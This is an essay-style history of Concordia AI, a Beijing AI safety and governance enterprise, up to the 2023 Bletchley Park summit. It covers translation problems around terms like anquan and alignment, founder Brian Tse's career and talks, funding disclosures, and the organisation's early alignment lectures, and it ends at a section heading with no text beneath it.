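# Concordia AI in China, from Its Founding to the 2023 Bletchley Park Summit

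## What Concordia AI is and the Chinese discussion it joined

Concordia AI (安远AI) is a small social enterprise in Beijing that works on the safety and governance of advanced artificial intelligence. It was called Concordia Consulting in its early years. Its founder and chief executive is Brian Tse, a former J.P. Morgan banker, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2023), a contributor page from a Singapore government conference. Up to November 2023, its staff translated Western AI safety research into Chinese and taught it, organised forums and gave advice inside China, and wrote in English about what Chinese scientists and officials thought of AI risk. They also attended the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that month. An issue of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China #4*, lists Concordia AI among several non-governmental Chinese institutions there. Its later work has been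 more technical. It published a framework for managing frontier AI risk with Shanghai AI Laboratory, which AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes, and in July 2026 it launched the second version of a platform for monitoring such risks, according to an update in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

Concordia AI was small, but it drew attention abroad in 2023, mostly because it could answer a question that had suddenly become urgent, which was whether China cared about the risks of AI and would act on them. In Carnegie Council's podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia's senior programme manager Kwan Yee Ng recalled that after the launch of ChatGPT some influential voices framed AI as a zero-sum contest between China and the West, and argued that China did not care about the risks or was unlikely to act on them. If they were right, there was little point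 in negotiating about safety with one of the leading developers of the technology. Few people outside China could check. As late as July 2022, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) complained in *China's Advanced AI Research* of a "near absence of data-driven research" by American and European observers on China's work towards more general AI, especially research that used Chinese-language sources. Concordia read those sources and wrote about them in English, and it released its long survey of the field on October 23, 2023, shortly before the summit opened.

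### Terms, and a problem of translation

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can match people across most intellectual tasks. Alignment (对齐) means making an AI system pursue the goals and values that its designers or users intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an advanced system. A badly aligned system may be only a nuisance while its operators can still switch it off, but it is more dangerous if they can't.

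Two of the Chinese terms do not correspond exactly to the English ones. One is 通用人工智能, which is usually translated as "AGI". Elmgren and Guest (2024) point out in *Chinese AISI Counterparts* that it most literally means general-purpose AI. The English term often implies a much more advanced system. Hannas and colleagues reviewed hundreds of Chinese documents and concluded that the phrase refers to a search for more broadly capable AI, which might fall short of, equal or exceed human intelligence. A Chinese city that announces support for 通用人工智能 may therefore only be planning to support better chatbots.

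The other term causes more trouble because Chinese has one word, anquan (安全), for both "safety" and "security". In English-language debate, "AI safety" often suggests catastrophic accidents and loss of control. In Chinese, the same phrase can also cover protection against hackers and the policing of politically sensitive content. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, cites a stock phrase among senior Communist Party leaders, that AI should be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". For years, he writes, the context suggested that the leaders meant national security and sovereign control over the technology. "Control" is therefore ambiguous too, since it can refer to the state's control over an industry or a human operator's control over a machine.

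FlagEval, a platform for evaluating AI models, combines these senses in its "safety and values" category. Elmgren and Guest found that the category covers whether a model helps with cyberattacks or discloses private information, which a British or American tester would recognise as safety problems, and also whether it slanders the Communist Party or harms the national image. It had no test for whether a model could escape human control.

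Analysts disagree about how much this ambiguity matters. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns Western readers against an "imagined convergence", citing as an example a December 2024 pledge on 人工智能安全 by DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other companies. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, agrees that one must be precise about the word but sees some use in the overlap. He told Sixth Tone, in *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024), that security rules could be a building block for dealing with more advanced systems, citing China's 2022 register of algorithms as an example. Tse recognized the problem early. The conference slides *Towards a global community of shared future in AGI* (Tse, 2019) list "AI safety vs AI security" first among the challenges and opportunities for cooperation with China. Where the sense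 of a Chinese text is unclear, Sheehan writes "safety/security", which is clumsy but preserves the ambiguity.

### The institutions

Five Chinese bodies recur in Concordia's history.

- The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a non-profit laboratory that dates from 2018 and draws funds from the Beijing city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology. It builds large models, runs FlagEval, and holds what Elmgren and Guest call arguably the most prestigious AI conference in China.
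- The Ministry of Science and Technology is the central government's science ministry. It has an expert committee on AI governance, whose chair in 2021 was the Tsinghua University policy scholar Xue Lan.
- The Chinese Academy of Sciences is the national academy, with research institutes of its own. Zeng Yi, among the most outspoken Chinese scientists on extinction risk, is a professor at its Institute of Automation.
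- The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) is a state-backed trade association under the leadership of a government think tank. It had more than 500 members by 2021, most of them large companies that do not specialise in AI.
- Shanghai AI Laboratory is a government-funded research institute that dates from 2020. By 2024 Sheehan counted it among the country's most prolific producers of technical research on AI safety.

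### The debate before 2023

Concordia's staff outlined the Chinese debate in their October 2023 survey. Some leading experts voiced concern about advanced AI as early as 2016, but they were exceptions. OpenAI's release of its large language model GPT-3 in 2020 led more academics to discuss the subject, though not enough for a dedicated session at either of the country's two top AI conferences. It became a common topic in 2023.

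That outline calls for caution because it comes from an organisation that took part in the events and whose work rests on the claim that a serious Chinese debate exists. The same caution applies to much of what is known about Concordia, since its own newsletters, reports and announcements are the fullest record of its work. Outside accounts help, but some also rely on Concordia's material. When Elmgren and Guest looked for Chinese counterparts to the British and American AI safety institutes, their short list of English-language sources for systematic review began with Concordia's publications and also included Sheehan's series on Chinese regulation and a book chapter by Angela Zhang. They later wrote a longer history with Singer, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (2025). Sheehan's article is the better check, because it relies on papers, speeches and government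 documents and never names Concordia.

The accounts differ on when concern about frontier AI began in China. Sheehan writes that it surfaced among the country's scientific elite "around 2020". Singer and colleagues place it among technical experts "since at least the late 2010s". Concordia gives the earliest date, 2016. The gap matters little, since one professor is enough for an early date and Sheehan is describing something closer to a trend.

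Individual Chinese professors had certainly warned about advanced AI. Tse quoted several of them in slides he showed at an AGI conference in California in January 2019. Zhou Zhihua, a leading machine-learning researcher, had warned that the arrival of strong AI would probably bring humanity's greatest survival crisis, and that serious researchers "should not touch strong AI". The philosopher Zhao Tingyang had written that AI might bring the irreversible end of humanity. Tse was trying to persuade a foreign audience that cooperation with China was possible, so he had reason to pick striking lines. In Zhao's case, though, there is separate evidence from Ding, who reported in his newsletter, ChinAI, that Zhao's essay treats superintelligence as an existential risk, distinct from nearer worries such as unemployment and AI weapons. Ding said he had never heard of Zhao until a friend sent him the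 essay, which suggests that such warnings were little known abroad.

Other early writing was more hopeful than worried. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, which works mainly from Chinese sources, traces the views of Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor who later led BAAI, back to a 2015 article on a machine "superbrain". Huang saw no fundamental barrier to building one and hoped it would be less narrow-minded than people are. He allowed that he might be too optimistic, and that whether humanity would meet angels or devils "remains to be seen". By 2019 institutions had taken up the subject too. BAAI convened universities and companies to write the Beijing AI Principles, which called for continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence. So it is fair to call the individual warnings of these years isolated, but the word is a little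 too strong for the period as a whole.

Hannas and colleagues give the strongest reason not to read the early record as a rising tide of alarm. Just before ChatGPT, they collected statements on general AI from a dozen or so prominent Chinese scientists and found them mostly eager for it. Huang appears there as an outspoken advocate of artificial superintelligence. Even Zeng Yi, whom they call a prominent safety advocate, was on record in favour of more general systems, on the ground that some general ability might help a machine cope with situations its designers had not foreseen. Their purpose was to track China's progress towards advanced AI, so they were looking for ambition and naturally found it. Still, the quotations are real, and they suggest that a Chinese scientist could warn about AGI and want to build it at the same time. (Plenty of Western ones do too.)

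The claim about GPT-3 has only partial support. Sheehan's "around 2020" fits the date, but he does not name GPT-3 as the cause. Hannas and colleagues record Wang Jinqiao of the Chinese Academy of Sciences saying in December 2021 that GPT-3 opened a new beginning, from specialised to general intelligence. But he was explaining the inspiration for his own institute's model, not expressing a fear.

In 2021, Huang, Gao Wen and colleagues published an article on the risks of AGI and possible countermeasures. That September, the Ministry of Science and Technology's expert committee issued ethical norms that included a call to keep AI "always under human control". Sheehan calls this the first hint that frontier safety had entered policy discourse, but notes that the norms were soft law from a single ministry. The following year's binding rules dealt with recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.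 They required companies to carry out safety/security evaluations, but the aim was to stop politically sensitive content and protect citizens' economic and social rights. Sheehan judges that extreme risks stayed on the margins of both technical and policy debate.

### 2023

ChatGPT changed that, and outside accounts agree with Concordia's on this point. In June 2023 BAAI gave a full day of its conference to frontier AI safety, where prominent Chinese and Western computer scientists discussed the subject. Chinese experts also signed two international letters. The first, from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause in developing models larger than GPT-4. Huang signed it, according to Logogram, and so did Zeng, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The second, released in May by the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco,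 was a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Zeng signed it too, as did other leading Chinese academics and industry figures, according to Singer and colleagues.

Signing a statement takes little effort, and Logogram considers the suspicion that the statements were for show. Some experts may well have wanted a place among the world's farsighted technologists, and all of them had to stay within the Party's limits. But Logogram points out that most of the statements it cites were in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, often in speeches to Chinese audiences, and were not promoted in English, which suggests they were not a performance for foreigners. That seems to me the better argument, at least for people like Huang who had been writing about the subject for years. The speakers' positions also matter, because academics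 fill Chinese government advisory bodies and, Sheehan argues, often have a stronger voice in policy than their American counterparts. By October, Xue Lan and Andrew Yao, the Tsinghua computer scientist and Turing Award winner, had joined Western researchers in a paper asking big technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

Even so, AI risk did not become a popular concern. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, a sceptical forum post, reports that ordinary Chinese conversation about AI centred on how badly Baidu's chatbot compared with ChatGPT. Safety research was also limited. Fu Jie, a visiting scholar in Hong Kong, was one of the few people in China then studying how to make advanced models interpretable. He told Sixth Tone that he spent less than 30 percent of his time on safety, partly because he could not find enough funding for it.

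## How and why it was founded

Brian Tse (谢旻希) was an investment banker before he took up AI policy, and by 2018 he was arguing in print for closer cooperation with China. Three texts from 2018 and 2019 recommended that other people do much of what Concordia later did, such as bringing Chinese and Western researchers together and advising foreigners on Chinese views.

### From banking to AI policy

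Tse graduated from the University of Hong Kong, according to the host of the Carnegie Council podcast, and worked at J.P. Morgan. He gave the fullest account of what came next in October 2025, in *Chinese AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said he had started in AI about ten years earlier, at Tsinghua University and a company working on deep-learning hardware. People were excited at the time about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, but he was more interested in the questions it raised about governing AI.

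He went to Britain and became a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that began at Oxford. A 2019 conference transcript describes him as an affiliate of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleagues studied threats to human survival. GovAI started inside that institute, so the two titles probably refer to the same position. He remained an affiliate after founding Concordia. SCAI listed the affiliation as current in December 2023, and GovAI still lists him.

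Tse was also a senior adviser to the Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies and non-profits that discusses good practice. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he consulted for OpenAI around 2019 on the social effects of its early language models and how to release them. One of these was GPT-2, which OpenAI at first held back for fear of misuse. His short biographies don't name OpenAI, though according to the Bush China Foundation's page on him, he advised some of the world's leading AI firms. He had also translated OpenAI's charter into Chinese.

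He did academic work on a smaller scale, sitting on the programme committees of AI safety workshops at three computer-science conferences and co-editing *Global Perspective on AI Governance* (全球视野下的人工智能治理) for Tongji University Press. He then returned to Beijing and did some work with BAAI, including on what he called one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution. He didn't name the principles in the interview, but the Beijing AI Principles of 2019 fit his description.

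### The case for China specialists

The earliest of the three texts is *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, published in 2018 by 80,000 Hours, a British non-profit that gives career advice. 80,000 Hours is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good and that prioritised AI risk early on. The article has no byline, but 80,000 Hours credits it to Tse and Benjamin Todd, the organisation's co-founder, in the notes to a podcast episode. 80,000 Hours has since revised the page, so some of the wording may date from after 2018.

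Todd and Tse began their argument with China's importance. The Chinese government had announced the previous summer that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. China also mattered for pandemics and nuclear weapons, but Todd and Tse thought its role in emerging technology was especially large. They wrote that it was probably the most important country in shaping transformative AI after the United States and Britain, and that Britain ranked so high only because DeepMind was based in London. They argued that people could not judge the scale of such problems without understanding China, and could not solve them without better coordination between Western and Chinese groups.

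Few Westerners could help. In 2013, American colleges had about 198,000 students of French but only about 61,000 of Chinese. Several AI risk groups in the effective altruism movement had sent representatives to conferences in China, but they struggled to find anyone who knew both the country and the movement, or who had contacts among the relevant Chinese experts. The paper warned that the movement's organisations would find it hard to use the judgement of a China expert who could not "speak the language of effective altruism".

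Their remedy was a small group of specialists. They guessed that the movement needed at least ten people who had spent three years or more living in China or studying the relevant subjects, with perhaps four of them focused on AI. Thirty or more might have to try for that many to succeed. These specialists could do research, work in government, or advise Western groups on how to work with their Chinese counterparts. They welcomed Chinese citizens but preferred those already well involved in the movement in the West.

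For the career advice, 80,000 Hours commissioned several weeks of research from an expert whom the article doesn't name. He had studied at Tsinghua and the University of Hong Kong, worked for J.P. Morgan in Hong Kong and an AI start-up in Beijing, and done projects with the Future of Humanity Institute. That is very close to Tse's own career. If the expert was Tse, he was describing a job for which he was already one of the few candidates, and it's worth bearing that in mind when reading the article's estimate of how badly the movement needed such people. (The article does call the research "very preliminary".)

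Much of the article explains why Todd and Tse did not want a campaign to convert people in China to effective altruism. The experience of 80,000 Hours had made them cautious. The organization had become known early on for "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate the money, and many people still thought this was its main advice despite repeated corrections. Todd and Tse called this problem lock-in. Articles stay online and first impressions are hard to change, so one bad message can damage years of later work. The consequences could be worse in China, where the one-party state is often wary of non-governmental groups that seek change from below. Todd and Tse thought a blacklisted group would find it nearly impossible to recover.

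The message was also hard to get right. The first Chinese translation of "effective altruism", 有效利他主义, implied great self-sacrifice, sounded foreign and could pass for the name of a political ideology. One possible translation of "existential risk", 生存危机, differed by only one character from 生化危机, the Chinese title of the *Resident Evil* games. English materials about giving to charities in Africa suited China poorly because international philanthropy was much rarer there. Todd and Tse suggested quoting Mozi, who wrote in around 400 BCE about concern for all people, instead of the modern philosopher Peter Singer. People with a deep understanding of China would have to develop materials from scratch for any Chinese equivalent of effective altruism. Todd and Tse recommended making a small number of strong connections with Chinese experts in the meantime.

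The warning was about mass outreach, particularly for effective altruism. It did not rule out teaching AI safety to specialists, since the authors approved of face-to-face discussion, books and academic articles. They also noted that China had no organisation working explicitly on long-term AI safety, so anyone who cared about the problem had to find another way to work on it, such as encouraging ethics and safety work at Chinese companies and labs.

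### Two talks in 2019

Tse spoke about AI specifically in January 2019, at the Future of Life Institute's Beneficial AGI conference. Early in his slides, he quoted a line from OpenAI's charter, in English and in his own Chinese translation, expressing the fear that the last stage of AGI development will become a race with no time for safety precautions. He then gave three premises for global coordination: AGI is a serious possibility in the coming decades, it brings significant uncertainties and risks, and both sides can gain from cooperating on AI.

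He supported each premise with Chinese sources. On timing, he cited Huang Tiejun's optimistic guess of 15 to 30 years and a survey of AI experts in which the Chinese median was 28 years. To show that companies were interested, he quoted a Tencent vice president who listed AGI as one of the three strategic directions of the firm's AI laboratory. On risk, he cited warnings from Zhou Zhihua and Zhao Tingyang and a statement from Zeng Yi about preparing students to prevent existential risks.

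The evidence for cooperation was weaker. It consisted of President Xi Jinping saying that China was ready to work with other countries on AI, and Vice Premier Liu He calling cross-border cooperation inevitable. Neither mentioned AGI in the lines Tse quoted, and leaders say similar things about many technologies.

Tse saw four ways to make progress:

- Researchers could work together on technical safety, as companies such as Huawei and ByteDance already worked with the University of California, Berkeley, on other subjects.
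- Chinese companies could join international alliances. Baidu had recently joined the Partnership on AI.
- Machine-learning researchers could strengthen the ties that already ran across borders through co-written papers.
- Chinese and foreign institutions could look for common ground in their ethical principles, many of which asked for AI to be safe and reliable (安全可靠).

To argue for joint research, he quoted a 2018 Chinese white paper on AI safety/security that recommended international work on problems such as opaque and biased algorithms. But the same passage also proposed overseas research centres to "track the latest research progress" and ended with the aim of moving from narrow to general intelligence. An American official worried about a technology race could have quoted it to argue against joint research.

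Tse ended the talk by asking his audience to support what he called an emerging "Beijing Consensus in AI safety" through local partnerships, contact with researchers and technical workshops. He also suggested further discussion of a "Track II" dialogue on AGI safety between China and the United States, meaning talks between experts who do not officially represent their governments.

Later that year Tse spoke at Effective Altruism Global, the movement's main conference. This time he organised the argument around three dangers and looked for evidence that countries could already cooperate on each.

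Tse began with accidents, citing the "flash crash" of May 2010, in which high-frequency trading algorithms helped cause a sudden trillion-dollar fall on the American stock market that spread to markets abroad. He took this as a sign that local failures in a connected world need global solutions. He cited as a precedent a nuclear security centre in Beijing, which was funded by both the Chinese and American governments and exchanged technical information to reduce accidents. His proposals for AI were fairly modest: researchers could attend one another's safety workshops, laboratories could measure their systems against common safety benchmarks, and international bodies could write technical standards.

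Tse used GPT-2 as his example of misuse. OpenAI's caution would achieve little if bad actors elsewhere could get the same technology, so he wanted laboratories in different countries to discuss shared norms on what to publish. Computer security had a somewhat encouraging precedent. One of the first computer worms hit a major American company in 1989, which led to the creation of FIRST, an international body through which organisations share information about attacks. Tse counted eight Chinese members and ten American ones.

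The remaining danger was a race in which developers neglect safety to stay ahead. Tse cited Uber's fatal self-driving car crash in 2018. He said engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared its sensitivity would make them look bad beside their competitors. To address this problem, his most ambitious proposal was that leading laboratories consider adopting a policy from OpenAI's charter, under which OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI and start helping it.

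For any of this to work, each side had to know that the other also saw the danger. Tse cited Fu Ying, a senior Chinese diplomat, who had said that China's technologists and policymakers agreed AI posed a threat to humankind. He also praised the Beijing AI Principles as China's most significant contribution on avoiding a malicious race. If those were the principles he remembered working on at BAAI, he was partly praising his own work. He also gave his advice about the OpenAI charter around the time he was consulting for OpenAI. Neither connection appears in the transcript.

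Tse acknowledged some of the difficulties. Countries had used rules such as "no first use" to make nuclear weapons less dangerous, and China had adopted that policy in 1964. But AI is a general-purpose technology, and he did not know how anyone would define a forbidden use of it or verify that a country had refrained. He also did not know whether countries could improve their defences without improving their means of attack. He set aside industrial espionage, the mixing of civilian and military research, and civil liberties, saying each deserved its own discussion. That was reasonable in a short talk, but these are among the main reasons people give for not cooperating with China.

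The audience asked Tse whether progress was possible without the Communist Party's approval. He objected to the assumption that government involvement was bad, and said a safety conference organised by Tsinghua with government support could still be a place for researchers to collaborate. When asked who was ahead, he said China was "nowhere near the U.S." in overall AI capabilities, because its companies cared more about products and near-term profit than about long-term research. That gap makes avoiding a race seem less urgent, though Tse said he was thinking five, ten or even twenty years ahead.

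His best example, given at the very end, was the reaction to a Chinese scientist who announced that he had edited the genes of babies. Hundreds of Chinese colleagues defended an international norm by condemning him in an open letter, much as scientists abroad did, and the government responded by setting out to improve its regulations. AI is a harder case because large companies and the state itself want it to advance, whereas the gene-editing scientist worked in a small laboratory with little backing.

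### From argument to organisation

Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that he founded Concordia to bridge the different worlds he had moved through and build a more cohesive global conversation on AI safety. He said he founded it "around that time", referring to his work with BAAI, but did not give a year. The organisers of Effective Altruism Global introduced him in 2019 without mentioning Concordia, and by February 2022 one of its research analysts was speaking at a conference in the field. Both facts are consistent with a founding date of 2020 but don't establish it.

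The analyst wrote one of the earlier insider descriptions of Concordia on the Effective Altruism Forum. In 2022 a user there, jskatt, asked in *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions?* whether anyone was introducing Chinese students and professionals to alignment. The analyst replied that Concordia worked to make AI safer and its developers more responsible, above all in China, and had just finished a lecture series on alignment. Another comment addressed the old worry about outreach, arguing that translating work on alignment might be less risky than translating effective altruism in general, and that readers did not need to accept the movement's wider ideas to see why alignment mattered. Concordia's early choices fit that reasoning, although the comment was not a statement of its policy.

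The organisation was then called Concordia Consulting. By the late summer of 2023 it had become Concordia AI, the name used in *AI Safety in China #1*, the first issue of its newsletter. A forum post that October, *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023), still credited the organisation's big survey to Concordia Consulting. The Chinese name, 安远, combines the first character of anquan with a character that means "far".

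Two of the staff who worked on Concordia's English-language reports had backgrounds much like those that Todd and Tse had recommended. Kwan Yee Ng had been a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute and had worked at Peking University with Wang Jisi, a scholar of international relations, according to Bush China Foundation's *Kwan Yee Ng*. Jason Zhou had researched Chinese technology and data policy in the Beijing office of the US-China Business Council, according to DigiChina's *Jason Zhou*. Ng had also held the Yenching scholarship at Peking University and Zhou the Schwarzman at Tsinghua, the two scholarships that the 2018 article had singled out for people who wanted to specialise in China. Many young people with an interest in China apply for both, so this doesn't show that either of them had followed the article's advice. Concordia could thus recruit people who had experience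 of Chinese institutions and could write for foreign readers, a combination that Western organisations had found scarce.

### Legal status and money

In the spring 2024 edition of Concordia's *The State of AI Safety in China*, Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024) describe their employer as a "certified social enterprise" and the only one in China that focuses on AI safety and governance. Chinese law has no separate legal form for social enterprises, so an organisation registers as a company or some kind of non-profit, and a certifying body may then recognise it as a social enterprise. Certification therefore gives some indication of an organisation's purpose, but not of who owns it or what it may do with a profit. Zhou, Ng and Tse don't say who certified Concordia or how it is registered.

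In its first newsletter, in 2023, Concordia described itself as an independent institution, "not affiliated to or funded by any government or political groups". It repeated this in its 2024 report and added a page on conflicts of interest. There it said that it advised on AI safety within China and had received consulting fees in the course of its work from various companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It said that none of these arrangements were related to the report and that it believed the findings were objective.

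Concordia deserves credit for volunteering this, but the disclosure does not name its clients, so a reader cannot tell whether any of them appear in the report's chapter on the safety practices of Chinese laboratories and industry. The disclosure also omits how much the clients paid, when they paid, and what share of Concordia's income came from fees.

The independence statement excludes governments and political groups, but it does not mention foundations or individual donors, Chinese or foreign. Philanthropic grants would not be surprising, because Tse had long-standing ties to effective altruism, and the 2018 article, in its current form, lists several organisations working in China that had received money from Coefficient Giving, a large American funder close to the movement. Concordia is not on that list, and neither the newsletter nor the 2024 report states whether it has received such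 a grant.

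## Translating and teaching Western safety research

Brian Tse was translating for Chinese readers before he founded Concordia. GovAI credits him with the Chinese version of OpenAI's charter, the short statement of principles that the company published in 2018, and he took the line in his January 2019 slides from that version. Concordia's own translations came around 2022. Several well-known books on AI risk also reached Chinese readers, but it is hard to establish what part, if any, Concordia played in that.

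### The texts and their translators

Concordia's staff translated "a bunch of AI alignment works" into Chinese to market a lecture series on alignment, according to the analyst who answered jskatt on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022. The analyst gave no titles. The works were probably articles and extracts, perhaps by the speakers themselves, but this is a guess based on the usual short length of material that advertises lectures.

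Other people were also translating safety writing into Chinese. Someone in the thread posted a reading list by Vael Gates, who had collected safety resources to send to AI researchers. Gates listed Chinese versions of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and Rohin Shah's *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of technical papers. The newsletter's translations appeared on its English website. Nobody in the thread connected any of the four with Concordia.

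Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in his book that machines that pursue fixed objectives are dangerous, and that machines should instead be unsure what people want and learn it from their behaviour. The book matters most here because BAAI's chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, and Huang Tiejun endorsed the Chinese edition in 2021. Zhang also discussed the book and AGI safety with Russell at BAAI's conference that year.

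Tse may have been involved in this edition. According to GovAI, he was "advising several AI authors on publishing in China", and 80,000 Hours' career guide *China-related AI safety and governance* mentions that translation advisers helped with the Chinese versions of *Human Compatible* and *Life 3.0*. But GovAI doesn't name the authors, and 80,000 Hours doesn't name the advisers. The Concordia analyst's remarks count against a large role for the organisation. In a conference talk in February 2022, the analyst cited the two endorsements as signs of Chinese interest in safety. When repeating the passage on the forum, the analyst then turned to Concordia's own work with the word "Separately", despite having an obvious chance to claim the book. Tse may well have advised on it personally, but there is no good evidence that Concordia translated it.

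The English subtitle of Russell's book is *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The Chinese edition is titled AI新生, roughly "AI's new life", with a subtitle about cracking the code of human-machine coexistence (破解人机共存密码). Replacing control with coexistence makes the book sound much friendlier, and would have given Chinese readers a different first impression of its subject. Publishers usually choose titles, so the change is weak evidence about the translation itself.

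### One sentence in two languages

The sentence on Tse's slide is a better test of translation because we know who wrote the Chinese and can compare it with the English. The table breaks the sentence into phrases and gives a literal translation of Tse's Chinese in the last column.

| OpenAI's English | Tse's Chinese | Literal rendering |
|---|---|---|
| "We are concerned about" | 我们担心 | We worry that |
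| "late-stage AGI development" | 通用人工智能在发展后期 | general AI, in the later period of its development, |
| "becoming a competitive race" | 将演变成一场激烈的竞赛 | will turn into a fierce race, |
| "without time for adequate" | 导致缺乏充足的时间 | leading to a lack of sufficient time |
| "safety precautions" | 进行安全防范 | to take safety/security precautions |

This is a good translation that would leave a Chinese reader with the right worry. 竞赛 is an apt word for "race" because it suggests a contest with a finishing line and is also used in the Chinese for "arms race". Tse wrote the slightly more intense "fierce" instead of "competitive", which would have been nearly redundant because 竞 already means to compete.

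Tse's translation changes the logic slightly. In English, "without time" describes the kind of race that OpenAI fears, and a very literal reader could conclude that a race with enough time would be acceptable. Tse added 导致 ("leading to"), which makes the race the cause of the shortage of time. OpenAI probably meant this, but the Chinese wording makes the argument firmer by putting competition itself at fault. Tse also applied "adequate" to the time for taking precautions, whereas OpenAI applied it to the precautions themselves, which could be poor even if there were plenty of time.

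"AGI" loses more in translation. OpenAI's charter defines the term near the beginning, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. On a slide without that definition, 通用人工智能 could also mean general-purpose AI, and a race in the later stages of developing general-purpose AI sounds much less momentous. Tse's audience at the conference could see the English above the Chinese, but a reader who saw only the Chinese sentence would have had to know the debate already to understand it.

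Tse also translated "safety precautions" as 安全防范. The phrase is natural Chinese, but it is also the standard name for the business of guards, alarms and surveillance cameras, which people in the trade shorten to 安防. The context makes clear that Tse didn't mean physical security, but the phrase still suggests keeping out an intruder, while OpenAI was worried about what developers might fail to check in their own systems.

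The same difficulty arises in translating from Chinese into English. One of Tse's slides translates the highest AI principle of Robin Li, the head of Baidu, 安全可控, as "safe and controllable". On the same slide, Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences calls for development that is 安全、可控、可靠, translated as "secure, controllable, and reliable". Because 安全 is translated as "safe" in one and "secure" in the other, an American reader would have thought Li was worried about accidents and Tan about hackers or foreign suppliers.

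A similar choice may have obscured the subject of an important Chinese text. Gates's list included *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which appears to be the English title of the 2021 article by Huang, Gao Wen and colleagues. According to the Concordia analyst, the article summarised approaches to alignment from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In English, such work would clearly be called AI safety, but the title uses the word "security".

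Concordia eventually adopted a rule for its English reports, which Zhou, Ng and Tse explained in 2024. They count accidents and misuse under "safety" and attacks on AI systems under "security". They leave out the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and the physical protection of laboratories, but include a model's resistance to hostile inputs, which falls under both headings. Where 人工智能安全 remains ambiguous, they put a slash between the two English words, as Sheehan does. This doesn't help when translating into Chinese, because both words become 安全. The translator has to add an explanation, for example by naming loss of control.

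"Alignment" seems easier to translate. The Chinese word 对齐 is a close match and is also used for aligning text in a word processor. Colleagues in Chinese technology companies also speak of "aligning" with one another before starting a project. Neither the English nor the Chinese word specifies what an AI system should align with. Paul Christiano, who spoke in Concordia's lecture series, has defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. Chinese writers often put 价值 ("value") before 对齐, which suggests alignment with human values in general.

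In October 2023, for example, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance announced a project with the English name "Deep Alignment", but Concordia AI translated its Chinese name, 人工智能价值对齐伙伴计划, as "AI Value Alignment Partnership Plan". The alliance said that aligning AI with human values had become "increasingly urgent". Three days later, a Chinese standards committee issued a draft on the security of generative AI services that listed content violating "socialist core values" as one of five categories of failure. The draft wasn't about alignment in Christiano's sense, but a Chinese company that read both documents could reasonably have thought that value alignment (价值对齐) and political compliance were parts of the same job, and a translator who uses the Chinese term can't prevent that reading.

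### The 2022 lectures and the fellowship

In 2022, just after the lecture series ended, the analyst described it on the forum as the first ever on AI alignment in China. This is Concordia's own claim, but it is narrow enough to be believable, since Russell's appearance at BAAI the year before was a single conversation.

The analyst named six speakers. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and a founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Brian Christian, who wrote *The Alignment Problem*, were known for popular books. The others did technical research. Shah worked at DeepMind, David Krueger taught machine learning at Cambridge, and Jacob Steinhardt taught statistics at Berkeley. Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to make ChatGPT. In RLHF, people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns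 to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that score well on that prediction.

Senior scientists in Beijing were reading the work of half of the named speakers before Concordia's lectures ended. Huang and Gao's 2021 article cited *Life 3.0* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that Christiano and Steinhardt wrote with colleagues at Google and OpenAI. Huang and Gao also acknowledged that AGI safety had received relatively little attention in China and recommended studying the international discussion, which is more or less what the lectures offered.

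China still had strict pandemic border controls in 2022, so the foreign speakers very probably appeared by video. The analyst did not say who hosted the lectures, how many people attended or what the attendees went on to do. Any judgement of the series depends heavily on who attended, because twenty doctoral students from strong laboratories might have done more with it than several thousand casual online viewers.

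Concordia's AI Safety and Alignment Fellowship is even harder to assess, because its dates, curriculum and number of participants are unclear. In this field, a "fellowship" is often a part-time course in which small groups discuss set readings, rather than a paid research post. In the forum discussion, jskatt had asked for a Mandarin equivalent of AGI Safety Fundamentals, an English-language course of this kind, and one participant argued for translating its materials before general works on effective altruism.

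The participant reasoned that people who began with the general works would still be several steps away from wanting to work on alignment, and would then find few organised ways to learn the subject in Chinese, perhaps none. A course gives them a way to continue learning. Another participant pointed out that Chinese material, unlike an English course, must get past China's internet censors.

A fellowship, unlike a lecture, could therefore find the few people who want to continue and keep them together for a while. Judging whether Concordia's fellowship did this would require a list of its fellows, to trace what they did afterwards.

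### The alignment survey

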